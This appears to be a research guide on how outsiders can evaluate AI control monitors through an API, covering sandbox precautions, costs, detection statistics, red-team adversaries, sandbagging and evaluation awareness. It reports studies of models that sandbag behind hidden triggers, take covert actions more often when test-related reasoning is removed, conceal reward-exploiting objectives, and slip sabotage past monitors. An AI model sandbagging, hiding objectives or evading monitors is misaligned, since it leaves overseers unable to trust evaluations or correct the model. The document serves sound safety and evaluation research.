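Government advice in the following weeks was broadly similar. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, three American agencies recommended single-use machines, minimal permissions and a strict list of allowed network connections. They also told evaluators to expect agents to find misconfigurations often. In November, the Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) also recommended short-lived credentials and a tested emergency shutdown, and warned against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

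Anthropic's practices don't apply to customers using models with the normal safeguards, such as Fable 5. That exemption is reasonable for cyberattacks, since Anthropic found that Fable 5's cyber filters would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. But those filters aren't designed to stop every harm that a control evaluation might simulate, and someone running an open-weight model on their own machines has no provider filter. Outsiders should probably follow the main precautions anyway. They lose little by turning off internet access if they install the necessary software beforehand and put copies of any websites the agent needs inside the sandbox.

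A control evaluation also needs protection separate from the monitor under test, because some attacks will get past that monitor. If the monitor were the only barrier between the agent and the internet, a successful attack in the experiment could become a real one. The network block should keep working even when every monitor in the scenario has failed.

### What a run costs

Each of the monitor's scoring requests in the earlier example uses 5,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, which cost 7.5 cents at the October price of GPT-6 Astra. An agent's steps are larger because the model rereads the task history each time. If a programming task takes 30 steps, with an average of 20,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens per step, including hidden reasoning, each step costs 30 cents, four times as much as a scoring request, and the whole task costs $9.

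That figure is probably too high, because providers charge less for input that the model has recently read. In AISI's tests on the Zero Energy network, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, or about $2.30 per million, according to Help Net Security. At that rate, the 660,000 tokens in the programming task would cost about $1.50. GPT-6.2 Astra's prices may differ from GPT-6 Astra's, so the two figures are best read as a range.

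The design of the study makes a much larger difference, as three ways of running the invented company's 200 simulated weeks show:

| Design | Agent tasks | Cost at $1.50 per task | Cost at $9 per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes only | 200 | $300 | $1,800 |
| Harmful changes plus 1,000 honest changes reused every week | 1,200 | $1,800 | $10,800 |
| New changes for every week | 200,000 | $300,000 | $1.8 million |

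Most outsiders would have to choose the middle design. It also reduces the cost of scoring, since the monitor can score each of the 1,200 changes once, for about $90 with GPT-6 Astra. The drawback is that every week contains the same honest work. If that work includes 20 changes that look very suspicious, they will fill the reviewer's list all 200 times. An evaluator could test several sets of honest changes to see how much the result varies.

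Longer tasks soon become expensive. Running 200 attacks as long as AISI's would cost 200 × $168 = $33,600 with GPT-6.2 Astra. At the median of 15.4 hours per run, the attacks would take about six and a half days with 20 agents working at once. These figures don't include the sandbox machines, the staff who write the tasks or any human reviewers.

Running fewer attacks is usually a safer way to save money than giving each agent fewer tokens. AISI has found that token limits change how capable a model appears, so they might give the red team a weaker adversary. Running 50 attacks instead of 200 reduces the cost of the attacks by three-quarters and increases the margin of error around an 85 per cent safety figure from about five points to ten.

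## How well can an outsider measure a monitor through an API?

An outsider with an ordinary API account can measure a monitor they designed. The hard part is producing enough transcripts, the records of everything an agent did in a run. If reviewers can read only 1 per cent of a model's work, the result depends on the harmless transcripts that look most suspicious, and a small study contains very few of those.

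### The procedure

1. Collect transcripts with known labels. The harmless ones come from honest runs. The harmful ones come from runs in which the red team's adversary attempted harm and a program confirmed that it succeeded. An outsider without a red team can start from MALT, a public set of labelled transcripts showing behaviour that undermines evaluations. According to METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), AISI has already used it to test monitors.
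2. Have the monitor score every transcript without seeing the labels or the attack policy.
3. Choose the threshold, the score above which the monitor raises an alarm, to fit the audit budget. With a budget of 1 per cent and 1,000 harmless transcripts, ten of them should score above it.
4. Keep that threshold and apply it to the harmful transcripts and to a fresh set of harmless ones. Report the share of harmful transcripts above it, and check that the fresh set produces about as many false alarms as expected.

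A monitor's true-positive rate is the share of harmful transcripts it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless transcripts it flags. In a real deployment, the audit budget has to cover all flagged transcripts, but harmful actions should be so rare that nearly everything the reviewers read is harmless. Evaluators therefore usually treat the budget as a limit on the false-positive rate. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) uses a limit of 10 per cent.

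A monitor that gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10 may have no suitable threshold. Suppose the budget allows flagging 1 per cent of harmless transcripts, but 4 per cent score 8 or more and only 0.2 per cent score 9 or more. Flagging from 8 upwards would exceed the budget fourfold, while flagging from 9 would leave most of it unused. Averaging scores, as Pramod and colleagues do, or using log-probabilities avoids this problem.

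The evaluator also has to decide whether to count alarms per step or per task. If a monitor checks each step of a 30-step task and wrongly flags 1 per cent of steps, it will raise at least one false alarm in 26 per cent of honest tasks, assuming the errors are independent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) deals with a similar problem by setting the threshold on the highest score in each group of related attempts. The same method works for the steps of one task.

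If the monitor is meant to prevent harm, the timing of its alarm matters too. Pramod and colleagues counted an alarm as correct only if it came between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the completion of the harmful goal. They studied misuse by outsiders, including users who split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. On those split requests, all the monitors they tested were poor at raising the alarm at the right time, even though some separated harmful from harmless transcripts well.

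### Why a good AUROC can hide poor detection

Researchers often summarise a monitor's performance with one number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1.

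A monitor with a higher AUROC can catch fewer harmful transcripts on a small review budget, as two invented monitors show. Monitor A scores every harmful transcript above 95 per cent of the harmless ones but below the other 5 per cent. Its AUROC is 0.95, but at a 1 per cent budget it catches nothing, because harmless transcripts fill the review list. Monitor B scores half of the harmful transcripts above everything else and scores the other half no differently from the harmless ones. Its AUROC is 0.75, but it catches about half of the harmful transcripts at the same budget.

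Gao tested a monitor much like Monitor A on agents that had read malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. It had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to allow 5 per cent false alarms, it detected none of the 38 harmful cases. This is partly because the AUROC is calculated over single attempts, while the 5 per cent limit applies to groups of ten. The monitor used the model's activations, which an API customer can't access, but the arithmetic is the same for a monitor that uses text.

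*Simple Features Beat Most AI Control Monitors* (Debsarkar and Nahata, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 as a monitor for hidden sabotage in programs. When Sonnet 5 had also written the sabotage, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.904 and caught 61 per cent of it at a 2 per cent false-positive rate. That is a much better result than Gao's with a slightly lower AUROC.

Other summary figures have their own problems:

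- Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and it depends on how common harm is. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, calculated that a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one if attackers had hijacked 2 per cent of sessions. A control evaluation has to tolerate low precision. If one change in 1,000 is harmful, even a perfect monitor that fills a 1 per cent budget sends reviewers nine harmless changes along with it.
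- F1 combines precision with the true-positive rate. It therefore also changes with the proportion of harmful transcripts, which in a test is whatever the evaluator chose.
- OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* multiplies the true-positive rate by the share of harmless cases that the monitor correctly leaves alone. This helps when comparing how much different models reveal, but it can favour a monitor that reviewers couldn't afford. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of harm with 10 per cent false alarms gets 0.81, while one that catches 80 per cent with 1 per cent false alarms gets 0.79.
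- *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) uses a version of AUROC that covers only false-positive rates from 0.1 to 10 per cent, on a logarithmic scale. It is better suited to comparing strong monitors, though a company with a fixed budget still needs the detection rate at that budget.

### How many transcripts are enough?

With 500 harmless transcripts, a threshold set for a 1 per cent false-positive rate depends on the five that score highest. A different sample of 500 would have a different top five, and so a different threshold. The table gives the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true false-positive rate and the cost of producing the transcripts, at the earlier estimate of $1.50 to $9 per agent task.

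| Harmless transcripts | Number above a 1% threshold | Plausible true false-positive rate | Cost of the agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.03–5.4% | $150–$900 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.3–2.3% | $750–$4,500 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.6–1.5% | $3,000–$18,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8–1.2% | $15,000–$90,000 |

This uncertainty carries over to the detection rate. Suppose the harmless and harmful scores follow bell curves with the same spread and the AUROC is 0.90. At a true false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the monitor catches 30 per cent of harmful transcripts. At 0.3 per cent it catches about 17 per cent, and at 2.3 per cent about 43 per cent. Two careful teams with 500 harmless transcripts each could therefore publish detection rates of 17 and 43 per cent for the same monitor.

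An evaluator who wants assurance that the monitor will stay within its budget has to be stricter. Gao gives the smallest number of independent harmless cases that can support such a claim:

*n* ≥ log(*δ*) / log(1 − *α*)

Here *α* is the highest acceptable false-positive rate and *δ* is the accepted risk of being wrong. With *δ* at 5 per cent, the evaluator needs at least 59 harmless cases if *α* is 5 per cent and 299 if it is 1 per cent. With only that many cases, the evaluator has to set the threshold at the highest harmless score. With 500 cases and *α* at 1 per cent, the threshold can drop to the second-highest score, so only one of the 500 would raise an alarm. Setting the threshold this high makes the monitor miss more harm.

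The same reasoning applies to harmful transcripts. A monitor that misses 1 per cent of attacks has about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of catching all of 300 independent attacks. An evaluator who sees no misses in 300 trials can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below about 1 per cent. This claim covers only the kind of behaviour that the red team tried, so a monitor that catches 300 attempts to delete a backup may still miss a wrongly approved payment.

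The trials also have to be independent. Running one attack 300 times with small changes of wording mostly shows how the monitor responds to that attack. Twenty different tasks with 15 runs each would be better, but the margin of error should still reflect that there are only 20 tasks. Evaluators can estimate this margin by repeatedly drawing a random selection of whole tasks, with all their runs, and recalculating the result.

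Most monitors miss some attacks, so the usual margin of error applies. If a monitor catches 85 per cent of 100 independent harmful transcripts, that margin is about seven percentage points either way. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) aimed for 100 confirmed examples of each flaw. They estimated that if 10 per cent of transcripts contained a flaw, people would have to read about 1,000 to find that many. Control evaluators can get harmful transcripts more easily because the red team can produce them on demand, although these may not resemble what a model would do on its own.

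### Labels that are wrong or too easy to guess

More transcripts don't help if the monitor can tell those with sabotage from those without it for an irrelevant reason. Debsarkar and Nahata examined a dataset that control researchers often use, in which some programs contain hidden sabotage. They trained a simple classifier that only counts words and word pairs. It had a higher AUROC than 20 of 24 open-weight models that other researchers had prompted to act as monitors.

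People had written the honest programs and language models had written the sabotaged ones, so writing style could be used to tell them apart. Facts about the programming problem could also help, because sabotage is easier to hide in problems with few tests. Debsarkar and Nahata didn't show that the 24 monitors relied on these clues, but a high score on such a dataset could come from recognising whether a person or a model wrote the code.

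Some of the labels were also wrong. Of the 172 sabotaged programs in the standard test set, 17 gave a wrong answer only on inputs that the problem ruled out, and seven others failed a public test. Bad labels mattered a lot when the researchers compared attackers on a set of programs that included their own. The Sonnet 5 monitor seemed to catch 77 per cent of the sabotage by older models but only 37 per cent of Sonnet 5's. On problems where both programs passed stricter checks, the figures were 78 and 61 per cent.

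An outsider can avoid much of this by having the same model produce the honest and the harmful runs, with prompts that differ only in the request for harm. Reporting how well a trivial rule does on the same data also helps. In four of the five ControlArena agent environments that Debsarkar and Nahata tried, a rule based only on the number of characters did better than chance.

Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. Mohl and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to search Inspect transcripts for flaws in public benchmarks. The models found between 17 and 93 per cent of the flaws that people had confirmed, depending on the model and the type of flaw. The researchers warn that their human graders may have missed some flaws, especially in long transcripts full of code.

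### What METR measured in January 2026

METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) followed essentially this procedure with agents that worked on a side task alongside their main one. It used six main tasks, such as finding an election result on Wikipedia, and nine side tasks that would take a person between about ten seconds and two hours. Some side tasks were harmless and others involved a security risk. The monitor read the transcript, the main task and a general instruction to look for unrelated work, then estimated the probability that the agent had also worked on something else. METR set the thresholds to give a 5 per cent false-positive rate on runs in which the agent did only its main task.

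METR compared models by their time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. Monitors with longer time horizons caught more of the side tasks, and agents with longer time horizons completed more of them without being caught. When monitors couldn't see the agent's reasoning, the ratio between the two time horizons helped predict how often the agent would succeed without an alarm. This matters for trusted monitoring, where the monitor is deliberately the weaker model. A detection rate measured against this year's agent will probably be too high for next year's unless the monitor improves too.

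Access to the reasoning text also affected the results. The figures below are averages over the monitors for runs in which the agent completed its side task.

| Agent | Caught without reasoning text | Caught with reasoning text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 52% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 78% |

METR corrected these numbers in July 2026, but the summary at the top of its post still contains the old claim that reasoning raised the catch rate for GPT-5 by more than 50 points. The corrected gain is 28 points.

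Outsiders could have used an API to run the tests that left out reasoning text, but METR needed OpenAI's cooperation to read GPT-5's raw reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR had only summaries, which are also what customers of the current flagships get. The gain for Claude may have been smaller because summaries leave out useful evidence, or because the monitors already caught 72 per cent without any reasoning and had less room to improve. An outsider could investigate this by giving the same monitor an open-weight model's raw reasoning and then a summary of it.

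The measurements are noisy. METR had about 120 harmless runs for setting the monitor's threshold, so the threshold for a 5 per cent false positive rate depended on about six of them. METR's 95 per cent intervals were at most about 10 points wide when it treated the threshold as fixed, but some were about 50 points wide when it included the uncertainty in the threshold. METR chose 5 per cent partly because a lower rate would have required many more harmless runs. At 1 per cent, the monitors would have caught fewer side tasks, and 120 runs would have been far too few to estimate how many.

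Some apparent misses were technical failures: the transcript was too long for an older monitor, and METR recorded a score of zero. This affected 23 per cent of the runs that GPT-3.5 Turbo reviewed. METR also hadn't trained or carefully prompted the agents to do well at the side tasks, and it thinks better prompting would improve the monitors too. The percentages are therefore better evidence of the direction of each effect than of how a monitor would perform against a determined model.

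### What carries over to a developer's monitor

General patterns, such as the advantage of a stronger monitor, probably also apply inside a company. An outsider's detection rate is much less likely to apply there, because it depends on the particular model, prompt, transcript format and threshold used. If the monitor is a copy of the model it watches, the outsider also has to test for collusion.

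Outsiders cannot see the prompt the developer gives the monitor. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) found that detection varied substantially with the wording of the prompt and the kind of misbehaviour. For some kinds, asking the monitor for evidence caused many more false alarms. An outsider who uses the same model as the developer but a different prompt could therefore get a very different result.

The developer's monitor may also read different material. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that OpenAI's internal monitor, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads both the agents' tool use and their internal reasoning. It sends suspicious cases to people after the session ends.

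Alarm thresholds transfer badly even between similar datasets. Gao set thresholds for a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, but the two main monitors had rates of 18.7 and 20 per cent on the test data. In Abbasi and colleagues' study, a language model prompted as a monitor separated hijacked from honest runs well on a benchmark it had not trained on (AUROC 0.93). But with its standard rule for raising alarms, more than 90 per cent of its alerts would be false if attackers hijacked 2 per cent of sessions. A developer can reset the threshold using its own agents' honest work, which outsiders can't see.

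A high score from the monitor is also only one stage of detection. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines what OpenAI and Anthropic publish about monitors that review internal agents' work afterwards. It concludes that outsiders can't judge how effective the monitoring is overall. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag simulated attacks, but later filters may discard some of the flagged transcripts before a person sees them. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every case that employees had reported independently, but this is weak evidence of effectiveness if employees notice only obvious cases.

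GovAI recommends that companies publish four figures: the share of model outputs they monitor, the share of simulated attacks that reach a human reviewer, the share of those that the reviewer escalates, and the delay before detection. It also recommends making the simulated attacks realistic. Suppose an outsider correctly estimates that a company's monitor flags 85 per cent of harmful transcripts. If the company monitors 90 per cent of its agents' work, later filters keep 80 per cent of the flagged transcripts, and reviewers recognise 90 per cent of the harmful ones they read, the company detects 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.90, or about 55 per cent. The outsider can't estimate the other three percentages through an API. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) describes real monitoring systems as varying in quality.

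The audit budget may be far below 1 per cent. AiNews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* reports that OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of internal coding sessions in about five months. About 1,000 conversations, many of them from deliberate tests, triggered moderate alerts and went to human reviewers. That is fewer than one in 10,000. By Gao's formula, an outsider would need about 30,000 independent harmless transcripts to support a threshold that strict, and producing them would cost between $45,000 and $270,000.

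## Can API access alone show the worst a model could do?

Someone with API access can find some of the worst things a model could do, but can't rule out worse ones. The model may refuse to play the adversary, hide some of its ability, or behave differently because it recognises the test. Even if a monitor catches 85 per cent of the harmful changes a red team produces, a capable model working against its developer might produce changes that are harder to catch.

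### Why the adversary has to be strong

Suppose an untrusted model could attempt four kinds of sabotage at the invented company, and the safeguards would stop them 99, 95, 85 and 40 per cent of the time. If the model chose the last kind, safety would be 40 per cent, but a red team that thought of only the other three would report 85 per cent.

In symbols, let *S*(*a*) be the share of attempts that the safeguards stop under attack policy *a*. Then:

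- worst-case safety is the lowest *S*(*a*) among all the policies the model could carry out;
- measured safety is the lowest *S*(*a*) among the policies the red team tried.

If the red team tries only attacks that the model could carry out, the lowest value it finds can't be below the true lowest value, apart from sampling error. A weak red team therefore makes the safeguards look better than they are, and more trials of the same attacks don't fix this. A real model might not know which attack works best, so 40 per cent is a worst case rather than a forecast.

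An adversary needs a plan and the skill to carry it out. People can supply both, since the monitor scores a harmful change no matter who wrote it. But people are slow, and a model that programs better than they do may write subtler sabotage. Their writing style may also reveal the attack, as Debsarkar and Nahata's work on sabotage datasets suggests. Most evaluations therefore need a capable model to play the adversary.

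*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) provides a rare measurement of how much the opponent's strength matters. In this AISI-led study, a red team built models that hid their abilities, and a blue team tried to identify them. The red team made only a token effort in a trial game. Given 40 person-hours, the blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the three honest ones.

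The red team tried much harder in the final game. The blue team had 160 person-hours and additional tools but classified only one of the five models correctly. If AISI had stopped after the trial, the blue team's methods would have looked fairly good.

### Refusals and filters

A refusal shouldn't count as a catch, because the evaluator learns little about the safeguards from it. But leaving refusals out of the calculation solves only part of the problem, because models refuse some kinds of attack more often than others. Suppose the red team asks a model to write 100 subtle bugs in the billing program and delete 100 backups. The model writes 90 of the bugs but deletes only 10 backups. The evaluator now has 100 attacks, mostly bugs, and knows very little about the more serious harm.

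An evaluator can reduce refusals through prompting, either by truthfully explaining that the company is fictional and the exercise harmless, or by choosing a less sensitive kind of harm. The explanation also reveals to the model that it is in a test, which is acceptable when the model has been instructed to play the adversary. Giving the monitor the same explanation would be a mistake.

A provider's filter may block an evaluator's request no matter how well they explain it. A model may also agree to help but then write a weak attack, and the evaluator can't easily tell whether the model was reluctant or lacked the skill. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) therefore asks developers to give outside evaluators versions of their models with fewer safeguards.

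Researchers who work with a developer can already use "helpful-only" versions of its models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used a helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet to write thousands of conversations showing bad behaviour, such as a secret preference for one country's interests. An outsider would probably use an open-weight model instead, so the simulated adversary would be only as capable as that model.

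### Sandbagging

A sandbagging model may accept the role of adversary but play it badly. An evaluator can look for hidden ability by giving better instructions, worked examples or more attempts, and checking whether the score rises sharply. The evaluator can also read transcripts for mistakes that look deliberate. This helped in AISI's trial game, where one of the sandbagging models sometimes made obviously intentional errors.

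Neither method worked well in the final game. The red team had trained two models, Cedar and Oak, to underperform. Cedar imitated a much smaller model on a wide range of tasks. Oak held back only on hacking challenges. A hidden trigger restored their full performance, which showed that they still had the abilities. The other three models had not been trained to underperform, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as switching languages mid-answer, to confuse the investigators.

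The blue team tried worked examples and 16 other system prompts. Some of the prompts, such as Bible verses, shouldn't have helped an honest model. But honest models improved too, sometimes with irrelevant prompts, and some improved more than Cedar. The blue team estimated a 25 per cent chance that Cedar was sandbagging and a more than 90 per cent chance that each of the honest models was, though the scoring rules probably encouraged extreme answers. It concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

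One of the honest models the blue team accused was a copy of the small model the team used as an honest reference. The red team had added layers that did nothing, to make the copy look bigger. The blue team expected more from a model of that size and became suspicious when it performed like a small one.

The blue team had more than API access. It had the weights and used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to look for signs of deception. The probes correctly pointed to Cedar, but they also reacted to an honest model that overused double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to change its mind. The team relied mainly on transcripts and prompts, so a team with only an API would probably have reached similar conclusions.

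In a second phase, the blue team could also train the models, and training exposed Cedar's hidden ability. After another 80 person-hours, the team now classified two of the five models correctly, Cedar and one of the honest models. But it had become less suspicious of Oak, which it hadn't had time to train on hacking challenges.

Taylor and colleagues caution that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate. The red team had also trained sandbagging directly into the models, so they didn't have to work out when to underperform. A current model that had to work this out might do so visibly in its raw chain of thought, which customers of the flagship APIs couldn't read.

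In a control evaluation, sandbagging could weaken the red team, and it could also lead an outsider to use a capable model as a trusted monitor. Outsiders usually don't know how large a closed model is, so they might mistake one like Cedar for a weak model. Trying several models from different developers as the adversary offers some protection, since they are unlikely to hide the same abilities, but it doesn't reveal what the most capable one is hiding.

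### Evaluation awareness

A model may recognise a test from its format, an unlikely story or an obvious opportunity to misbehave. Some models write in their reasoning that they are being tested, and an evaluator can count how often they do. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) calls such counts a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

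A model can suspect that it is being tested far more often than it says so. Apollo Research reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model stated its suspicion 0.8 per cent of the time, while methods that read its activations found unstated suspicion 6.5 per cent of the time. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites other Anthropic research that found internal signs of test recognition on 26 per cent of problems in a programming benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent of real conversations.

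Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared probe results with written replies in six open-weight models. In every model, a probe at some layer could distinguish test prompts from ordinary conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. But across three replies to each of 1,000 test prompts, at least 93.9 per cent of every model's replies gave no sign of suspicion. The probe's score also barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The test prompts were benchmark questions, which differ from ordinary conversations in subject and style, so the probe may partly have detected those differences.

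A model can behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and measured how often it took covert actions. The rate rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when they removed its thoughts about being in a test. In another experiment, inserting such thoughts lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites earlier work in which the size and direction of this effect varied between models.

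An outsider can't edit a current flagship's reasoning in this way, but can change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as

ED = *P*<sub>T</sub> − *P*<sub>D</sub>

where *P*<sub>T</sub> is how often the behaviour occurs in situations that look like tests and *P*<sub>D</sub> is how often it occurs in situations that look like real use. If a model schemes in 5 per cent of obvious tests and 25 per cent of realistic situations, the differential is −20 percentage points. A developer that accepts any rate up to 10 per cent would approve the model on the basis of the tests and be wrong.

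A single average can't reveal this. A model that misbehaves in every realistic situation and in no obvious test has an average of 50 per cent across an equal mix of the two. So does a model that misbehaves half the time in both. The evaluator has to measure the two conditions separately, which takes only an API:

1. Write each task in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work.
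2. Ask people who don't know which is which to tell them apart, and note what gives the test version away.
3. Run both versions on the same model and compare the results.
4. Remove the giveaways one at a time to see which of them changes the behaviour.

The runs needn't be very expensive. An evaluator needs about 430 independent runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent. At $1.50 to $9 per agent task, the total for both versions is roughly $1,300 to $7,700.

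The ordinary version is hard to make convincing because a model may detect clues that people miss. If it recognizes both versions as tests, the two results will match, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that the model behaves the same way in tests and real use. Some tasks exist only as tests, so they have no ordinary version.

Even professional evaluators can run out of time to deal with a model that recognizes tests. Apollo Research declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. Heidari and colleagues attribute the decision to how often the model said it was in a test. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the system card as saying that the experiments would also have taken significant time to develop. Apollo had received its first version of the model 12 days before the launch.

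Evaluation awareness is probably less of a problem for control evaluations than for alignment tests. An alignment test checks whether the model misbehaves on its own, so a model that recognises the test can behave well to pass it. In a control evaluation, the red team tells the adversary to attack, so its inclinations matter much less, though it could still hold back. The monitor might also catch more attacks during an obvious exercise than during months of routine work, which would make the safeguards look stronger than they are. Outsiders can test their own monitors for this with the same paired method.

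### What teams with more access found

In an auditing game that advocates of deeper access often cite, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit flaws in the way training rewarded it, and to conceal that objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that four teams who didn't know the objective investigated the model, and three found the objective. Goyal, Cen and Ho add in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to API access failed.

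This shows that a competent API-only investigation can miss a hidden objective. It is weak evidence of how often that would happen, because only one team had API access alone. It also doesn't separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data. If the data revealed the objective, a developer could help auditors a great deal by sharing it, without giving them access to the model's activations.

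*AuditBench* is a much larger comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. The researchers gave the investigator different tools and repeated each investigation 16 times.

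| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat, including system prompts | 35.5% |
| Chat plus automated prefill | 51.6% |
| Chat plus automated sampling of the user's side of the conversation | 53.2% |
| Chat plus automated continuation of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat plus changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three automated text tools are black-box, and they did better overall than any tool that used activations, although the best of those helped with some models. But all three text tools need features that an ordinary customer of a flagship API doesn't get. One needs prefill, which Fable 5.1 rejects, for example, and the other two require the user to bypass the normal chat format. An outsider testing a flagship is therefore closest to the first row.

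The investigator did no better with prefills or text openings than with ordinary chat when it had to write them itself. It did better when a second model generated many different openings for it. On the models with the most resistant training, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A stronger investigator might have used the tools better, but hidden behaviour that emerges by itself may be harder to find than behaviour that researchers planted.

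### Trading access for queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues asked whether an auditor could make up for limited access with more queries or more computing power. They simulated audits in which a probe trained on labelled examples acted as the auditor. They jointly varied how much of the model the probe had access to, how many queries it could make, and the probe's size.

Level curves show the results. Like a contour line on a map, each curve joins all the combinations that give the same audit quality. If one curve includes both "high access, few queries" and "low access, many queries", the auditor can make up for less access with more queries. If a curve runs parallel to the axis for probe size, a larger probe makes no difference there. Each point shows the best of 64 runs, so the curves are somewhat optimistic.

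The first audit measured whether small classifiers treated two groups differently. More queries and larger probes generally reduced the error more than extra access did. That makes sense because the audit measured a difference between averages of the model's outputs, which a black-box auditor can see.

The auditor's level of access determined the result of the second audit, which tested whether a developer had answered a query honestly or had substituted the model's response to a different input. With only the model's yes-or-no prediction, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. Seeing the raw score behind the prediction raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and seeing the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by a further 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05.

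These models were small classifiers with five inputs, and their yes-or-no answers contained very little information. A language model's reply contains far more, so an auditor with API access might do better than chance. The result still shows that queries can't replace deeper access when the answers don't contain the evidence.

The third audit used four language models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. The probe had to tell honest replies from lies after a system prompt had told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. These are the average AUROCs:

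| What the auditor could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Most of the benefit came from that one layer, which added 0.13 on average, while each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With 30 times as many transcripts, an auditor without the layer could nearly match one who had it. Results also varied widely between models. With only the reply text, the probe reached 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and only on Mistral could more transcripts make up for the missing layers.

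The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they weren't trained on. With every layer and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance in one new setting, where a model chose a different answer from its usual one when its user appeared to have harmful intentions. Performance in that setting was best with log-probabilities and fell slightly when the probe also used hidden layers, perhaps because the probe had learned details specific to the original lies.

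A determined adversary could well produce an unfamiliar kind of lie, so the lower figures are more relevant to control. But the three audits measured how well an auditor recognises something in responses already collected, and none asked the auditor to make a model do its worst. A red team would use its queries and computing power to search for better attacks, and Goyal and colleagues don't estimate how much access this search could replace.

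### Apollo Research's case for white-box access

Apollo Research has argued for deeper access for years. It contributed to a 2024 paper on the subject, and its summary, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), says that knowing a model "does the right thing for the right reason" is better than seeing it behave well. In May 2026, Apollo made a more urgent version of the argument, based on evaluation awareness.

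The argument is that models recognise tests, often without saying so, and may behave better because of it. Evaluators can confirm this effect only by editing the model's reasoning or changing its activations, and an ordinary API allows neither. On this view, they must therefore assume that awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result, and models will get better at hiding their awareness as they improve.

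Apollo Research asks for at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning access and model versions with fewer safeguards. It also wants evaluators to have access to activations by default wherever they can reasonably suspect sandbagging or evaluation awareness. If a developer's own staff can suppress a model's awareness of tests, Apollo wants outside evaluators to get an equivalent tool. Apollo is paid to test unreleased models, so it would benefit from these changes.

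The o3 experiment supports the central claim that test awareness can hide bad behaviour. AISI's game does too, since the probes detected something about Cedar that transcripts and prompts had not revealed. But the claim that evaluators can confirm the effect only with deeper access is too strong. The paired method of Vishwarupe and colleagues can reveal a difference through an API, although it can't show what caused the difference or prove that none exists.

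The evidence that access to activations helps is mixed. In AISI's game, the blue team had activations and still lost. In *AuditBench*, tools that used them did worse than the best text tools, and in the lie-detection study most of their value came from one layer and shrank on new kinds of lies. Apollo Research says that activations are harder to suppress through training than a model's visible outputs. That may be true, but AISI's red team caused false alarms with double negatives, even though the rules barred it from training models directly against the probes.

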